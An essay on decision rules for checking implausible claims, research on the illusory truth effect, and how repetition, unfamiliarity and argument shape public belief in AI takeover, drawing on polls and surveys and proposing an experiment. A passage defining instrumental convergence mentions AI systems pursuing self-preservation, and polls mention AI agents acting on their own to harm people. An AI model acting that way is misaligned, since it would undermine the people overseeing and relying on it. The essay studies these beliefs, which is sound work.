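A person needs much weaker reasons to check a claim than to believe it. Suppose a colleague tells a researcher that a common software setting has been corrupting her data. The claim sounds absurd to her, and rejections of this kind are wrong only 1% of the time. But if she is wrong to reject it, she will lose 1,000 hours of work, and a two-hour check would catch half of such errors. The check would therefore save her five hours on average, which is more than the two it takes.

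The average saving from a check is:

saving = chance that the rejection is wrong × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error

The expected benefit of the check here is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 5 hours. The check takes 2 hours, so she gains 3 hours on average, even though she will find nothing at least 99 times out of 100. The table shows how the answer changes with the chance of an error and the hours lost to one.

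| Chance the rejection is wrong | Cost of an error | Average saving | Worth a two-hour check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 hours | 5 hours | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 hours | 0.5 hours | No |
| 1% | 100 hours | 0.5 hours | No |
| 10% | 100 hours | 5 hours | Yes |

A worrying result doesn't mean that she should believe the claim. Suppose the check also wrongly supports one false claim in 200. Of 20,000 claims like this one, 200 are true, and the check supports 100 of those, along with 99 of the 19,800 false ones. A claim that the check supports therefore has only about an even chance of being true, so she should look further before she throws out her data. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the claim is true falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

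The weak point of this rule is the 1%. She has to estimate it from how often similar rejections turned out to be wrong, not from how absurd the claim feels. She may have a good record of this for claims about familiar equipment. For a kind of claim she has never been able to follow up, her estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and the rule can then give either answer.

People can also exploit the rule, because anyone who invents a claim can invent a large loss to go with it. If claims that threaten larger losses are more likely to be invented, rejecting them should be less likely to be a mistake.

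### Judging accuracy at first sight

Most experiments on remedies deal with the opposite mistake, in which people believe a false claim because they have seen it before. Researchers often test whether it helps to ask people to judge if claims are true when they first see them. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, found that it does, but only if people know enough to recognise the false claim.

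In the last two experiments, students rated statements for either interest or truth. They then rated the truth of those statements and new ones from 1 to 6, straight away (68 students) or two days later (89 students). Finally, a multiple-choice test showed which falsehoods each student knew enough to reject, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

| Kind of falsehood | Rated interest first: new → repeated | Rated truth first: new → repeated |
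|---|---|---|
| Known, tested straight away | 2.66 → 2.95 | 2.44 → 2.32 |
| Unknown, tested straight away | 3.93 → 4.07 | 3.87 → 4.02 |
| Known, tested after two days | 2.67 → 2.87 | 2.61 → 2.52 |
| Unknown, tested after two days | 3.96 → 4.10 | 3.91 → 4.08 |

Rating statements for truth first removed the effect of repetition for known falsehoods but made no difference for unknown ones. The researchers analysed only the false statements and included true ones to keep people from answering "false" every time. The experiments therefore can't show whether judging accuracy first helps people accept true claims.

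The dependence on knowledge is less certain than these results suggest. Bell and colleagues asked 519 people to judge claims about products with invented brand names, so nobody could have known anything about them. Rating truth first still removed the effect of repetition in a test about a minute later. The researchers think that people sometimes remember their earlier verdict and rely on it instead of on how easy the claim is to process. That would explain why the protection fades within days.

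Judging accuracy seems to help outside Western countries and student samples too. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024) includes surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Among people who first rated how interesting false COVID-19 headlines were, repetition raised accuracy ratings by 4.4% in India and 7.0% in the Philippines. The researchers also found that repetition affects professional content moderators, and that prompting them to think about accuracy protects them.

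Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes research in which Brashier and co-workers offered participants a $1 bonus for accuracy. The bonus didn't reduce the effect of repetition, even when the researchers repeatedly reminded participants of it, and analytic thinkers responded to it no better than others.

### Warnings before and after exposure

Warning people that some claims are false helps if they get the warning before they read the claims. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, ran three experiments with 220, 282 and 404 people. Participants read 36 trivia claims, half of them false, and later judged these and 36 new ones. The table shows the share of claims people rated on the "true" side of the scale.

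| Experiment and delay | Warning | New claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 3–6 days | None | 51% | 70% |
| First, 3–6 days | Before reading | 51% | 60% |
| Second, 20 minutes | None | 48% | 78% |
| Second, 20 minutes | Only before judging | 46% | 80% |
| Second, 20 minutes | Before reading and before judging | 53% | 65% |
| Third, 20 minutes | Only before judging | 49% | 76% |
| Third, 20 minutes | Before reading and before judging | 50% | 61% |

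Jalbert and colleagues found that warning people before they first saw the claims roughly halved the effect of repetition, while warning them only before they judged the claims had no effect. They suggest that asking whether a claim is true already alerts people to possible falsehood, so a late warning adds nothing. They cite an experiment by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which a late warning helped, but only when it explained the effect of repetition in detail and included instructions for resisting it.

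Many experiments on repetition include early warnings, and Jalbert and colleagues argue that they therefore underestimate the effect of repetition in everyday life. That may be right, but Ye and colleagues do not include general warnings among the features they single out as most important in their meta-analysis. They also report that labeling individual claims "disputed" had little effect, while labeling them "false" removed the effect of repetition.

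Early warnings lowered belief in true and false repeated claims by about the same amount, so they did not make people better at telling the two apart. Whether a warning helps depends on how many of the claims are true. Suppose people accept 70% of repeated claims without a warning and 60% with one, whether the claims are true or false. If 10% of the claims are true, the warning raises the share that people judge correctly from 34% to 42%. If 90% are true, it lowers the share from 66% to 58%.

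### What would help true claims

To avoid wrongly rejecting true claims, people need a remedy that can raise belief as well as lower it. In Bell and colleagues' experiment, some product claims were labelled as summaries of a rigorous scientific study. When people first judged the claims, they rated these as truer than claims with no source, and rated advertising claims lowest. About a minute later, without the labels, they still rated the advertising claims slightly lower than those with no source, but no longer rated the scientific claims as reliably truer. Thinking about accuracy had preserved little of their trust in good sources.

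A source seems to help more if people can see it when they judge the claim. In experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues, an expert source made claims more believable, in addition to the effect of repetition. Naming a good source can therefore help people accept a true claim that sounds odd, but it will also make an expert's mistakes more credible.

Practice with feedback can also correct errors in both directions. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched simulated outcomes of a chance process, one after another, and then estimated probabilities quite accurately on problems that people usually get wrong. This training works only for processes that somebody understands well enough to simulate.

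Whether considering alternatives helps is harder to assess. Jalbert and colleagues think early warnings work because distrust brings alternatives to mind. A reader who has learned that some claims are false may respond to "Biking is the first event in a triathlon" by wondering whether swimming comes first. But the researchers didn't measure what people thought of, so this explanation is a guess.

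Kahneman and Klein recommend a related method for planners, which Klein calls a premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. The method is based on evidence that people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. A person can use it to test her own gut rejection by supposing that the claim has proved true and writing down how that happened.

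But people who explain or imagine an outcome tend to find it more plausible whether or not it is true, as Connell's students did with the teacher and the vase. A person who lists only the ways the claim could be true may convince herself of it. She should spend as long listing what would prevent the outcome, and then see which items on either list she can check.

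## What the evidence implies about claims of AI takeover

Research on repetition and plausibility predicts that people new to the claim that AI could take over will tend to find it less plausible than the arguments alone would lead them to, and that people who hear it every day will tend to find it more plausible. Both predictions hold whether the true probability of a takeover is large or tiny.

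### Hearing the claim for the first time

A newcomer who hasn't heard the arguments has two reasons to doubt that AI might take over: the claim is unfamiliar, and she can't think of a way it could happen. The lack of an explanation probably matters more. Researchers have found only a small penalty for claims that are just unfamiliar, whereas students in Connell's study accepted about twice as many strange stories when they first wrote down a cause. Asking a newcomer how AI might take over should therefore raise her rating more than telling her a second time that it could. She should also be more confident in rejecting the claim at first than she will be later, because she doesn't yet know of anything that conflicts with her answer.

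A listener who knows something about computers may have a specific objection that she can check, such as that engineers can switch the machines off. In a survey of 111 people with training or publications in machine learning, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

Few adults are new to the idea of AI takeover. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that films such as *The Terminator* have given people both a picture of it and the impression that it is fiction. The research on repetition does not clearly predict how these viewers will judge the claim. A film may work like a label that marks the claim as false, which tends to make people judge it slightly less true. But people also forget where they learned things, and a viewer who forgets the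 film may still feel that machines turning on people is a known danger.

### Hearing the claim every day

If someone's colleagues talk about AI takeover at lunch, the claim should seem truer to her each of the first few times she hears it and hardly any truer after that. She will also have rehearsed particular stories of how a takeover would unfold. The stories make the outcome easier to imagine, and they may lead her to give a detailed scenario a higher probability than the probabilities of its steps allow. If her colleagues all learned the stories from the same book, she may mistake their agreement for independent support.

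Daily exposure to a claim doesn't always increase belief in it. If someone's friends mention AI takeover only to make fun of it, each mention suggests that the claim is false, and that person should come to believe it less.

How much repetition could increase belief in the claim depends on how plausible people already find it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In the threshold model, where repetition adds the same amount to everyone's hidden belief, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would raise that share to 34%, and a gain of 0.4 would raise it to 42%. If repetition affects claims about AI as it does trivia, it could therefore raise the share of believers much more for those claims than for the claim that the Earth is square.

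### What polls have found

Most polls ask about extinction, which overlaps with takeover but isn't the same. AI systems could gain lasting control and leave people alive, or a person could use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone without any AI system being in charge. Americans seem to see the difference. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about something closer to takeover and found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

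Polls also tend to ask how concerned people are. A person can be very concerned about an outcome she thinks has a 1% chance, so concern is a poor measure of how true people judge a claim to be.

Few Americans seem to regard the claim as absurd. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov reworded the survey so that it no longer assumed this was possible, the figure was still 46%, and 10% called the outcome impossible. MarketingProfs reports that the share who were concerned had dropped to 36% in a YouGov survey in late 2024. YouGov (2025) found that it was rising again, and YouGov (2026), a survey of 1,099 people around the start of April, found that it was 45%.

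Concern about extinction was about the same in spring 2026 as three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable and the warnings had been in the news throughout. If repetition were driving concern, it should have risen and then leveled off. The drop in 2024 fits that pattern only if people heard the claim less often that year and the effect of having heard it before had faded.

Answers to a more general question do show a quick rise and then a plateau. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 38% in December 2022, 52% by the following summer and 52% again in June 2026. This resembles the curve for repeated trivia, but ChatGPT had come out only weeks before the December poll. The same curve would appear if people had learned once what a chatbot can do.

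The averages also hide a political split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so neither the advances nor the number of warnings can explain the gap alone. Perhaps liberals and conservatives heard the warnings from different people, or trusted the same people to different degrees.

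In late September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Concern may really have jumped since the spring, but it is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed.

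### Whether people who have heard more believe more

If repetition matters much, people who have heard a lot about takeover should find it more believable than people who haven't. In the YouGov survey from late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. The gap was smaller in a 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, where 43% of people who had worked in tech feared that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of everyone.

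Field's survey measured knowledge more directly, by asking experts how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Another was "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than the people checking them. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research rather than because they disagree with it.

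The correlations are weaker than that conclusion suggests. Knowing the terms had correlations of −0.10 to −0.30 with the beliefs that AIs will be mere tools, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. Even the strongest of these accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers. Knowing the terms had almost no correlation (−0.06 to 0.09) with the belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77% of the sample held. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

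Self-selection could account for much of the remaining correlation between knowing the terms and worrying. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered, about 10%. Ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most from a fellowship programme that Field had joined. They knew the terms best and worried most, and some presumably learned the terms because they were already worried. A small group of such people can create a weak correlation in the whole sample even if learning the terms changes nobody's mind.

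Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was speaking about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little.

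The audience showed no link between how much people had heard about AI takeover and whether they worried about it. That is some evidence against a strong effect of repetition, but the audience had chosen to come, which could hide a link. Suppose that in the surrounding city, 40 of every 100 people who have heard a lot about takeover are worried, and 20 of every 100 who have heard little. If half of the first group attend whether or not they are worried, 20 of those 50 attendees are worried, or 40%. If the talk attracts 10 of the 20 worried people in the second group and only 15 of the 80 who aren't worried, 10 of those 25 attendees are worried, which is also 40%. The two groups in the audience would then be equally worried, even though in the city people who had heard a lot were twice as likely to worry.

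### What happens when people hear the arguments

At the Harvard event, Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, partly with objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey before and after the event.

Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. People answered by ticking a range, and these figures are the midpoints, so the median moved up by one range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The table groups people by how much they said they had heard about the subject and leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

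| Heard before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard less moved more. None of the ten experts moved up, but they may not differ from the people who had heard a great deal. If each expert had the same 22% chance of moving up as that group, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of them would.

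The survey asked about prior exposure only after the event. Someone who had just learned a great deal might have realised how little she knew before and ticked "a little" instead of "a moderate amount". That could produce some of the pattern in the table. Although the poll was anonymous, respondents may also have been polite to the speaker, who co-wrote the survey.

Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience. This is some evidence against the prediction that an argument will make newcomers less sure by giving them a second answer to consider. But these newcomers had not begun by firmly rejecting the claim, and being confident in an estimate of 50% is different from being certain that something is absurd.

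Short written arguments had much less effect in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked about 570 Americans in 2024 to estimate the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimate again. The average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. If the people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 17. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3 points.

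The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. AI Impacts attributes this to the counterarguments, because estimates rose overall in later rounds that left them out. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of separate small polls, and people weren't randomly assigned to them. People at Harvard also heard objections, but their estimates still rose on average, perhaps because Soares was there to answer the objections.

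Other results from the same polls suggest that readers were not always responding to the arguments. One of the eleven "arguments" was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least. A reader suggested this was because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, which is lower than the estimates many people had already given.

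Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four texts to read, including a passage on AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, as a comparison, a news article that didn't mention extinction. Agreement with statements about risk shifted slightly towards concern, but not by more than chance could explain. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

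### Which messages people find compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw several sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

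This is weak evidence that people find extinction hard to believe, because participants were asked which messages would move them to act, for example by signing a petition. The test also ranked the themes against one another, so one had to come last even if people found all of them convincing. Jain's poll supports the distinction between belief and priority, since 27% of voters thought extinction likely but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

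Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, say the results were weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger they have never experienced. They didn't test any of these explanations on the people who ranked the messages. Someone who finds a message about extinction unpersuasive may have decided that extinction is unlikely.

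### Repetition, selection, arguments or news

If people who hear more about AI takeover worry more about it, there are four possible explanations. Repetition may make the claim feel truer, worried people may seek out the subject, or people who hear more about it may have learned good arguments. Developments in AI may also have given them new grounds for concern. Kestin and Soares mention, for example, that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade before forecasters expected.

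Self-selection probably explains much of the gap between the Harvard audience's average of 50.5% before the talk and the 24% that Americans gave AI Impacts. It can't explain why the same 89 people gave higher estimates an hour later, though it could have exaggerated the rise if people who disliked the talk left without answering. Advances in AI can't explain the rise either, since AI changed little during that hour.

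The remaining explanations for the change in the audience's views are repetition and learning, since the audience heard many times that AI could kill everyone and also heard reasons to think so. Both explanations predict that newcomers' views will change most, because newcomers have the most to learn and because the first few hearings of a claim raise its judged truth more than later ones do.

The AI Impacts polls are some evidence against repetition being the main influence. Readers who saw counterarguments had also just read that AI might destroy humanity, yet most of those who changed their estimates lowered them. If repetition had mattered most, their estimates should have risen. But the compelling argument about music production makes it hard to conclude that people were weighing reasons.

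Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about AI's present problems. According to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. The study is large enough to detect small effects, but it did not test whether repeating a claim makes it seem truer.

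### An experiment that would isolate repetition

No published experiment appears to have repeated claims about AI takeover to people without giving arguments for them. The closest studies test whether repetition affects language models. Such an experiment on people would be fairly cheap and could separate all four causes by randomly assigning participants to five groups.

| Group | What people read during one week | Cause it would reveal |
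|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Unrelated statements about technology | None |
| Claim repeated | "AI will take control of humanity", five times, with no reasons | Repetition |
| Denial repeated | "Humans will keep control of AI", five times, with no reasons | Repetition in the other direction |
| Argument | The claim once, with the best case for it | Learning |
| News | What current AI systems can do, with no mention of takeover | New evidence |

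Random assignment prevents self-selection, because worried people would be as common in one group as in another. The experiment includes the denial because repetition should make either claim more believable. If hearing five times that humans will keep control raised belief in that claim as much as repeating the takeover claim raised belief in takeover, the effect would not be specific to AI takeover.

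While reading, people should rate how interesting each statement is, not how true it is, because judging truth at that stage largely removes the effect of repetition. They should be tested a few minutes after the last statement and again a month later, since a rise in ratings that disappears within weeks couldn't explain lasting beliefs. They should rate the truth of both claims on a fine scale and then type a probability into an empty box. AI Impacts found that people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because the buttons for very low chances made such answers seem more acceptable.

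Participants should also rate how important and interesting the claims are, so that researchers don't mistake a general rise in ratings for a rise in judged truth. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) combines every question asked at first exposure with every question asked at the test. The same design would work with people, although it would need many more participants.

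Most repetition experiments show each person a mixture of repeated and new statements. That design is risky here because someone who has read five times that AI will take control may find every other statement about dangerous AI more believable too. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires a larger sample. The usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is about 16/d² people in each, where d is the effect size. The few studies of repetition with separate groups found an average effect size of 0.17, which gives about 550 people per group and 2,800 in total. People who find the claim absurd would need a still larger sample, because their answers have little room to fall or rise.

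Finally, the researchers should ask everyone who rejects the claim what would prevent a takeover. If repetition or a story changed the ratings only of people who couldn't name anything, it would be influencing people who had no reason in mind, without overcoming the reasons others gave.

If the group that read only the bare claim found it no more plausible than the comparison group did, repetition would be a poor explanation for why people in AI circles worry. If the claim's plausibility rose as much for that group as for the group that read the argument, someone who hears the claim every day would have reason to distrust her own conviction. But a week of reading statements on a screen is a weak imitation of years among respected colleagues, so a null result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

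### Why the cause of a reaction does not settle the claim

If the experiment showed that repetition substantially raises belief in AI takeover, that would be a fact about the people who believe the claim, and AI could still take over. Similarly, if researchers proved that people laugh at the claim because they can't picture how a takeover would happen, the claim would be no more likely to be true.

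People should correct for such an effect and keep the rest of their judgment. Suppose two people have weighed the same arguments, which alone would lead both to put the chance of a takeover at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One hears the claim every day, and repetition has doubled her odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. The other first heard it yesterday, and its strangeness has halved his odds to 1 to 18, or about 5%. If both learn exactly how much they have been influenced, both should return to 10%. It would be an overcorrection for her to drop to zero or for him to jump to 50%, because the influence explains only part of her belief and part of his doubt.

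Nobody knows how large the correction should be. People who try to make one may overdo it, particularly when it favours what they already wanted to believe.

Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity could be true of most sceptical experts without making any of them wrong. Some gave Field specific objections. One complained that a text extrapolated naively from a graph, and that trends can't be used that way. A reply has to address whether the trend will continue, not how many alignment terms the expert knows. Calling believers victims of science fiction has the same problem. Films may explain where they first met the idea, but the arguments don't depend on the films.

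The cause of a belief does matter when somebody uses the number of believers as evidence. If 73% of Americans are concerned because they all heard the same few warnings, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the warnings themselves. Likewise, laughter is weak evidence if most people laugh because they haven't heard an argument. Even if we ignore how many people are concerned or laugh, the two people in the example still have the arguments that led them to 10%. Experiments on repetition can't show whether they weighed those arguments well, because that is a question about AI.
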